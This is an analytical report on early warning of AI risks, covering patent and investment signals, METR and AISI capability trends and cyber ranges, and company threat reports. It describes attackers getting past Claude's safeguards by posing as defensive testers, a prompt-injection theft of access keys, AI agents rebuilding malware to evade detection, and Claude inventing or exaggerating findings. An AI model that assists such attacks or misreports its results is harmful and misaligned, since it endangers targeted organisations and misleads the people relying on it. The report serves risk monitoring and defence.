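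The start-up signal came almost two years earlier, when the Montreal company Lyrebird announced software that could copy a voice from one minute of recorded speech (The Next Web, *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice*, 2017). The public could try the software by the time The Next Web published *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018). Google researchers then published their own method (Jia, 2018).

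| Date | Event | Distance from the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Lyrebird announces its software | 23 months before |
| January 2018 | The public can use a test version | 14 months before |
| May 2018 | Google files its patent application, still unpublished | 10 months before |
| June 2018 | Google's researchers publish their paper | 9 months before |
| March 2019 | Criminals carry out the fraud | |
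| November 2019 | Google's patent application becomes public | 8 months after |

On these dates, the start-up moved first, and the patent became public too late to warn anybody. The European Patent Office's *Speech style transfer* (2020) belongs to another voice-imitation patent family, first filed in February 2018. With the usual delay, that filing would not have been published until August 2019, also after the fraud. However, these are only two families rather than a full series, and applicants had patented older methods of altering voices long before.

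The start-up's lead also needs some qualification, because Stanford HAI's series counts investment deals rather than product launches and would have included Lyrebird only after it had raised $1.5 million. The hiring data do not show which signal came first, because Stanford HAI compares text-to-speech job adverts only for 2024 and 2025, when they rose from 1,047 to 1,900. Public tenders could hardly have given warning of this fraud, since the criminals used commercial software against a private firm.

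The 23 months of warning also look more useful in hindsight than they were. In April 2017, Lyrebird was one of several companies working on synthetic speech, and the journalist who covered its launch imagined a fake clip of President Trump declaring war rather than a fake phone call about a payment.

### Tests of prediction

Researchers have checked some of these indicators against later events, but only commercial or technical successes. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies* (2012) used older data on citations between American patents to "predict" a field that the US patent office later made a separate class. One successful backtest is weak evidence of the method's precision.

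*Citations or dollars?* (2021) compared companies' patents from their first five years with the economic value of their later patents. The best predictions combined the early patents' economic and technological value. By this measure, Intel and IBM were hidden gems and Amazon was a declining firm. Amazon became one of the world's largest companies, which suggests patent value is a bad proxy for the importance of a business built on software and logistics.

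Analysts can also use patents to rank technologies. *Identifying Emerging Technologies and Leading Companies using Network Dynamics of Patent Clusters* (Tsesmelis, Dolamic and colleagues, 2022) does this for cybersecurity, using the estimated value of each patent and the links between technologies and companies. It highlights start-ups with few but influential patents. This list is useful for deciding which companies to contact, but it does not show whose products criminals will misuse.

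*The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on job adverts. It traced phrases for new technologies through patents, adverts and companies' calls with investors. Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. Related hiring spread to other places as each technology matured, but very slowly. Adverts may therefore help show which regions a technology will reach later.

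CSET's investment series counts past deals and is not a forecast. To test it as a warning system, an analyst could set a threshold in advance, such as 20 newly funded companies in a field within a year, then list every field that crossed it and count how many had a documented harm in the next three years. This would measure both precision and lead time. Looking back from known harms to earlier deals, as in the voice-cloning example, measures only lead time.

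### Commercial interest and exposure

The main objection to all four series is that they measure commercial interest and not danger. A popular product may be harmless, while a dangerous one may attract no investors. The reply is that harm depends partly on how widely people use a technology:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × average loss

Data on patents, investment, hiring and procurement give information about the number of AI uses. If uses grow tenfold while better safeguards halve the probability of harm per use, expected harm still grows fivefold.

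Electricity supply is a good example. State Grid Corporation of China had 291 generative AI patent families published in the ten years to 2023, and 853 in 2024 and 2025. WIPO links the increase to managing the grid, predicting equipment failures and planning infrastructure. In the United States, the share of utilities' job adverts that listed AI skills rose from 2.0% to 2.9% in 2025. These figures don't show that the systems are unsafe, but officials responsible for preventing blackouts have good reason to ask how they fail before the first incident.

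The reply is much weaker for hazards that need only a few users. A handful of criminals can do serious damage with a tool that hardly anybody buys, and in such cases the number of legitimate users is almost useless as a measure of the risk.

### Why AI is a hard case

A drug company usually needs a patent because rivals could analyse its product and copy it. An AI developer can keep its training methods secret on its own servers. Patenting a method would publish it, and the patent would be difficult to enforce because copying is hard to prove. Software is also harder to patent, since European law excludes computer programs "as such" and American courts reject patents on abstract ideas.

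Patent counts can misrepresent a company's importance in AI development. According to WIPO, OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, while State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, had 1,144 generative AI patent families. OpenAI's filings mostly cover product features such as image generation and text editing, and WIPO infers that the company relies on trade secrets and speed. Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025) reports that OpenAI says it will use its patents only "defensively" and that Meta had concentrated on open-source development. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), also notes that some AI companies rely more heavily on trade secrets.

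Free publication weakens the link further, because someone with the skills to use published work needs neither a patent nor an investor. In the 2018–19 academic year, before Google's patent application on voice cloning became public, a master's student in Liège wrote a thesis on the subject, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019).

A separate difficulty is that the same general-purpose model can draft a business letter or a fraudulent one. A $65 billion funding round is a strong sign that Anthropic will build larger systems, but it doesn't show what those systems will be able to do. Secretive developers still have to recruit, so job adverts are probably the most informative of the four series about them. But these developers can word their adverts vaguely and may not mention models they have built but not released.

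## Tracking AI capability trends to anticipate risks

Evaluators can directly test what each new AI model can do and track how fast the results improve. If successive models complete increasingly long cyberattacks in tests, officials can estimate when one will be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, does such testing. Its first trends report drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). METR, an American research non-profit, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities.

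### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure of AI capability, the task time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

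METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluators work. They choose self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they have no reliable human time, they use an estimate. Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. For each model, the evaluators fit a logistic curve, which can be written as:

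probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *k* controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Requiring a higher success rate can shorten the horizon considerably. If *h* is 320 minutes and *k* is 0.6 (an invented value), the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 32 minutes.

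The last step is to plot the natural logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 986 days later. The logarithm rose by ln(320 / 3.5), or 4.52, so the slope is 0.00458 a day and the doubling time is 151 days. METR's line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

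### How much the fitted period matters

To project the trend, an analyst doubles the latest horizon once for every doubling time that passes. The table starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The final column uses an invented danger threshold of 40 hours, about a working week.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Time until 40 hours |
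|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours | 12.5 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 90 hours | 8.5 months |

A ministry that needs a year to prepare would have time to spare on the first line and would be too late on the last. The longer period has more data but includes years when developers built models quite differently. The shorter one shows a change of pace sooner but is based on few models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, only six data points supported METR's first hint of a speed-up.

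That commentary also gives a reason to doubt the fastest trend line. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and developers can no longer increase that share so quickly. The choice of period therefore depends on a judgement about why progress sped up as well as on the statistics.

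The measurements are noisy too. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Errors in the human times could also inflate the best models' horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible.

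Overestimating every horizon by the same proportion shifts the date of a warning less than using the wrong slope does. If every true horizon were 30% below the measured one, the trend would reach any threshold about half a doubling time later, or roughly 46 days on the fastest trend line. Switching between the first and last trend lines moves the date by more than ten months.

METR updated its time-horizon series on 20 November 2026, a year after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A horizon of a week is about twice what the trend since 2019 had predicted, and less than half of what the trend since 2024 had predicted. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime,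 but it suggests that an official who relied on the trend since 2019 would have prepared too slowly.

### Britain's cyber trend

AISI applies the same idea to hacking. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Just over a third of the task lengths come from timing experts, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI mostly reports horizons at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) to compare models over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

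In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two further models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed far above both trends.

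A time horizon of 16 minutes takes more than three years to reach eight hours if it doubles every 8 months, and almost two years if it doubles every 4.7 months. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

AISI checked whether its February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also compared its result with METR's software data, which gave 4.2 months for a similar period. These checks make it unlikely that the estimate was an accident of the sample, but they could not show that the next two models would follow the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether those two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

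The institute also has two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack after gaining initial access. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had done worse, so an evaluator who tests a model only once, before its release, can miss a later jump in capability.

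Each new estimate put the rate higher than the last. For a government, this was an early warning and a reason to bring defensive work forward before anyone could say which estimate was right.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

An evaluator can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Once it completes nearly all of them, the curve has to be extrapolated beyond the longest task, and small changes in the data change the result a lot. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. AISI's longest task was 12 hours.

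Six long tasks are also too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model's true success rate on eight-hour hacking tasks were 61%, and each task were an independent draw from all such tasks, the model would still complete all six about 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore consistent with a wide range of true success rates. Running the same six tasks again adds little, because it can't reveal weaknesses that a new task might expose.

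AISI limits the number of tokens a model can use, which keeps scores low enough for it to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates the danger, because an attacker can pay for more tokens. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more. It would make sense to publish an uncapped figure for assessing the threat alongside the capped one used to track the trend.

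The lasting remedy is harder tests, such as the longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Such tests are slow to build and need human judges, so evaluators will probably keep running out of hard tasks whenever models improve quickly.

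### From a trend to a danger threshold

To turn a trend into a warning, somebody has to decide what level of capability is dangerous. AI companies set thresholds in their safety policies, mostly as verbal descriptions, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement. There is no standard formula for converting these levels into hours on METR's scale.

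Even if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, the danger doesn't necessarily grow steadily. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might change nothing for an attacker, while going from eight hours to sixteen could be enough to take over a network.

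Test scores are easier to interpret when compared with people's. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology on AISI's test questions. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed this level in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But it adds that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as a researcher in the laboratory, so it also tests planning and troubleshooting.

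Another useful measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, lag behind the best models. AISI estimates this lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. When a closed model crosses a capability threshold, the lag gives defenders a rough estimate of how long they have before criminals can run something similar. To finish in time, a software repair programme that takes a year would have to begin before the closed model crosses the threshold.

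All of these projections assume a constant pace, but AI may now be changing it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace doubles, the doubling time halves, and capabilities will arrive earlier than the old trend predicts.

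METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, with great uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters for forecasting because a company can run out of money to add, whereas better models could keep making research faster. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on, and METR's estimate includes models Anthropic has not released.

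The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. A government can use these paths as scenarios to identify which precautions it would need in all three. METR's findings since the report came out in February 2026 make the accelerating path harder to dismiss.

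In China, the research organisation Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from Chinese, American and European developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores capability and safety separately. The safety score is a sensible addition to a capability trend line, because a model that refuses dangerous requests poses less risk than an equally capable model that complies.

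### Benchmarks and real harm

Critics object that success on a benchmark is weak evidence of what a model can do outside it, because the tasks are tidy and have clear answers, unlike most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original METR data, which ended in early 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Time horizons also vary by subject. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

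Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. Using these records, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

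One reply is that a fixed gap only delays the warning, by about 18 months at METR's latest rate, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on real tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Both findings can be true if models are getting better at long tasks while still making mistakes on short ones. Whether those mistakes matter then depends on who is using the model.

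A model that fails half the time is a nuisance to an employer but may still be useful to an attacker, who may be able to try again. A model that completes a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This is a good reason to prepare for attacks before models reach the reliability that employers want. However, real defenders can notice a failed attempt and block the next one. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the institute warns that its results do not show how models would fare against defended systems.

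Benchmark trends are probably a better warning for cyberattacks than for hazards that depend on laboratory skill or on judging people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Hacking is similar, since an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked. For the other hazards, evaluators would need to test people working with the models, which takes much longer than running another benchmark.

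## Threat intelligence on the misuse of generative AI

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about hostile actors, their methods and their aims. It covers what attackers already do, whereas capability tests measure what a model could do for them. AI companies can contribute a lot to threat intelligence because they hold records of how people use their models. A company may notice a fraudster asking its chatbot for love letters to twenty people well before any of them goes to the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes cases of romance scams and covert political campaigns.

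### From a lead to a published case

In what analysts call the intelligence cycle, they follow up a lead, gather evidence, weigh explanations, act, and pass on what they learned, which often produces new leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, includes a good example, the investigation of "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

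A lead may be an automated alert, a tip from another company or a batch of odd posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation around a supposed expert community in Israel.

The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports on their own work, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). Those reports mentioned a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which OpenAI's analysts could then look for outside ChatGPT. The centre had a website and local staff who interviewed experts, and the operators seemed to control it through an invented woman named Mia Clark.

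Analysts also look at an operation's infrastructure, meaning the websites, servers and outside accounts it depends on. OpenAI's October report covers an Iranian operation that offered articles to real news outlets under the names of seven invented Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's public information showed that the account of one "American freelance writer" was based in Iran.

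The analysts then decide which accounts belong to the same actor. Accounts that work on the same unpublished document are probably connected, but shared slang is weaker evidence because unrelated people may use it. If the analysts wrongly link two groups' accounts, they will treat the groups' activities as one plan, and this error will affect the rest of their analysis.

Analysts have to consider competing explanations. The Dark Clark reports could have been an accurate record or an attempt to impress whoever paid for the work. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI could not confirm all the claims, and the operators had asked its models for incidents to take credit for. The evidence suggested that the local staff did not know whom they worked for, though they could have been accomplices.

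A piece of evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the fake journalists' operators are in Iran. If 80% of operators in Iran would leave a location trace like the one on Instagram, but only 2% of operators elsewhere would, the trace is 40 times as likely to come from an operator in Iran. It therefore raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The same trace can't distinguish an Iranian ministry from an Iranian firm working for hire, since both would leave it equally often. OpenAI thought the activity looked like that of a hired firm.

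OpenAI banned the accounts, told the relevant authorities and published its findings. It did not disclose how many accounts there were or who ultimately ran them. It put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. No operation in OpenAI's earlier reports had reached that level. But the centre's unwitting employees produced most of Dark Clark's original content, so the rating is weak evidence about the danger of generative AI.

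### Probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies distinguish how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is. British government assessments use a yardstick in which "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. Analysts judge their confidence separately, based on the sources and the reasoning. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% estimate based on a single informant.

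Company reports are less exact. Anthropic's newest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes its attribution of one espionage group as "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. This is a modest claim, because the evidence could also fit other groups.

### Indicators that expire and habits that last

An indicator of compromise is a trace that defenders can search for, such as the address of a hostile server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It is precise but quickly goes out of date. The Russian group in Anthropic's report, which the company labels GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If the products detected it, the agents rebuilt it until they didn't. Each new version has a new fingerprint, so a published list of old fingerprints soon fails to catch the malware.

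Attackers' patterns of behaviour last longer than the files they use, because changing a pattern means learning a new way of working. GTG-20006 could replace its files automatically, but it kept abusing legitimate sign-in procedures to get into people's email.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, catalogues such patterns. Its ATT&CK catalogue covers attacks on computer networks in general, and the newer ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and the techniques for achieving each one. It also includes case studies and countermeasures.

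Anthropic's report describes a case of prompt injection, which ATLAS lists as a technique. A criminal group, GTG-50020, hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and obtained the system's access keys. The group then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. Preparing for prompt injection would have given a company some protection against any group using it, whereas blocking GTG-50020's server address would have worked only until the group moved to another server.

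Most of the hacking in the companies' threat reports belongs in ATT&CK rather than ATLAS, because the attackers used AI to break into ordinary systems. ATLAS's case studies include researchers' exercises as well as real incidents, so an entry shows that an attack is possible but not how common it is.

AI makes patterns of activity less useful for identifying who is behind an operation. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is responsible, because a lone hacker can download much of what a state team once had to build. Account evidence can also mislead. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

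### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used its Claude model to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September.

The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few intrusions succeeded. They got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. AI agents did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims and shared its findings with government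 agencies and industry partners.

The evidence was Anthropic's own record of what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the attack to the Chinese state with "high confidence". Anthropic did not publish its evidence for this attribution. According to the full report, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

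Outside security researchers objected most that the report contained no indicators such as server addresses, file fingerprints or log extracts, so nobody else could search their own networks for the same group or check the attribution. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that the group had relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which existing defences could detect.

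The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If an attack takes 60 steps and people carry out 6 of them, AI does 90% of the work. But the 6 may include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal, and without them there would be no attack.

Anthropic answered only part of this. Its announcement first claimed thousands of requests per second, which it later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for several groups, but these don't help verify the older case. In the same report, Anthropic says that the operating model of November 2025 had since spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to individuals.

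Google later found comparable automation using its own evidence, which makes Tentler's doubt much less convincing. It doesn't support the attribution to the Chinese state, because later attacks by other groups don't show who was behind GTG-1002. An official could reasonably have prepared for automated attacks based on the 2025 report, but should not have made a diplomatic protest based on it alone.

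### What each company counts

The newest large reports from Google and Microsoft are Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, and Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026). Their figures measure quite different things from those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports.

| Company | Period covered | Main unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | Hostile groups, in seven areas of harm | At least 39 group labels |
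| OpenAI | Articles from July 2025 to October 2026 | Influence operations | 2 operations, almost 100 planted articles in one of them |
| Google | Third quarter of 2026 | Attack tools and exploited software flaws | 22 previously unknown flaws exploited in August |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | Intrusions its staff investigated | 23% began with phishing, up from 7% |

The number of Anthropic's labels comes from Malpedia, an index of malware research that the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE maintains. Malpedia lists 37 labels for the report but omits at least two that the report discusses. Google's figure for August comes from ynet's *גוגל* (2026).

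These numbers can't be added together, and only some of them measure AI use. Microsoft's phishing figure covers every intrusion that began with a fraudulent message, whether or not AI wrote it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) suggests that generative AI probably explains part of the increase, but also reports that the share for other social engineering (tricking people into giving access) fell from 15% to 7%. The combined share of the two categories rose from 22% to 30%. If investigators changed how they sorted cases between them, this smaller rise is the better measure.

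Counting the groups that use AI has also become less informative. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that we can now assume everyone uses it in some way. It seems more useful to record what the AI did, for example whether it wrote a message, chose a target or carried out the break-in.

### A British forecast to 2027

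In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises the public on cyber defence, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The report uses the government's probability yardstick, so readers can compare its judgements with later events.

| Judgement in May 2025 | Probability | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it | Almost certain | Microsoft puts the median time from discovery to a working attack well below 24 hours |
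| More state and non-state actors will gain AI-enabled tools for intrusion | Highly likely | Anthropic finds the GTG-1002 operating model among spies, criminals and political hackers |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will happen before 2027 | Unlikely | Google finds a tool that can discover a flaw and break in with nobody directing each step |

The first two judgements were right but fairly safe. The NCSC noted in 2025 that the time between disclosure and attack had already fallen to days, so it was extending a visible trend.

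Google found a tool called exploit_agent that compares software before and after a security update, works out what the update repaired, and attacks sites that have not installed it. Its operator targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google had identified hostile actors fully automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws.

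It is debatable whether that counts as an "advanced" attack. The tool relied on published fixes, and Adnkronos' *L’AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the most sophisticated intrusions still need substantial human work. One occurrence also would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a probability of 25–35% happen fairly often. Still, automation went further by late 2026 than a reader of the forecast would have expected. AISI's early estimates also understated the speed of the cyber trend.

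### Blind spots

In September 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen hostile actors use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Ten weeks later, Google announced exploit_agent. But Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) dates the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack to early July, two months before Google's statement. Google was describing only what it had seen itself, and readers could easily take it to mean that no such use had occurred anywhere.

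An AI company has a narrower view still, because it sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that hostile activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one model. If a criminal uses one company's model to plan a fraud, a second to write the messages and a third to imitate a voice, each company may see only a part that looks harmless. The companies could partly fix this by sharing evidence quickly, but they would have to avoid exposing innocent customers' conversations.

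Sharing threat intelligence cannot help with open-weight models, because their use leaves no central log and no company can close the user's account. exploit_agent can use local open-weight models as well as commercial services. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones at conducting complex attacks, which fits AISI's range. As attackers move to models that no company monitors, published cases of misuse could fall while misuse rises.

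Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse". They show what some attackers can do, but nobody can calculate from them how common such misuse is. If a company publishes 10 cases one year and 30 the next, misuse may have tripled, or the company may have hired more investigators. It would help if companies also published how many accounts they investigated and banned in each category, using the same rules every time.

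The companies also have commercial interests. Google introduced an AI security product in response to the findings in its November report, and a dramatic case can advertise how capable a company's model is. However, admitting that spies used its product embarrasses a company. When Anthropic's September report came out, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the company's claims could not be verified, which is a fair complaint about much of the evidence.

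A lack of detected misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation (using a model's output to train another). Anthropic's safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have hidden their activity better or found that cheaper models were good enough.

### When a trick becomes a warning

Most discoveries in threat reports need only a local fix. The political hacker with the stolen keys used a previously unknown flaw in the website software WordPress to break into at least four sites. That method stops working once developers fix the flaw and site owners install the update. People scanning for AI risks therefore do not need to add an entry for every flaw.

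The discovery matters more widely if unrelated groups adopt the method, if it works against many kinds of target, and if it continues after the first group loses its accounts. In November 2025, GTG-1002 did not clearly meet any of these conditions, because the evidence was one company's account of one group. It was a weak signal with a potentially large impact. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen many groups using the same method, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. This was enough evidence to treat automated hacking as a general hazard two months before Google's finding.

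Independence matters in this count. Anthropic describes several criminals with separate tools as affiliates of one collective, ShinyHunters, so they are weaker evidence of spread than the same number of unconnected groups. Five news articles about one company's report count as one observation. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is stronger evidence. When Anthropic announced GTG-1002, it noted that its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and an error in those tests would not explain a real intrusion.

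Waiting for several groups takes time, and how long a scanner can wait depends on the harm. For a new style of phishing message, a few weeks of checking will usually do little damage and prevent some false alarms. Anthropic's seven areas of harm also include biological misuse, where waiting for a second case could mean acting too late, so one credible case should go to the responsible officials at once, with a plain statement of how weak the evidence is.

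## Expert horizon scans of AI and bioengineering

Many biological hazards have produced no cases of misuse to investigate, so horizon scanners have to ask experts what could go wrong. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues developed the best-known procedure for this and have used it since 2009 to look for new threats and opportunities for wildlife. He and others later applied it to bioengineering, the use of engineering methods to alter or build living things. Their panels identified several issues that combined AI or automation with biology.

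### How the procedure works

In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe a recent round in which 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues that few conservationists knew about and that might matter within 5–10 years. The participants also asked their contacts for ideas, and consulted about 700 people in all. This produced 96 issues, which fell to 88 after the organisers removed six outside the scan's scope and merged the duplicates.

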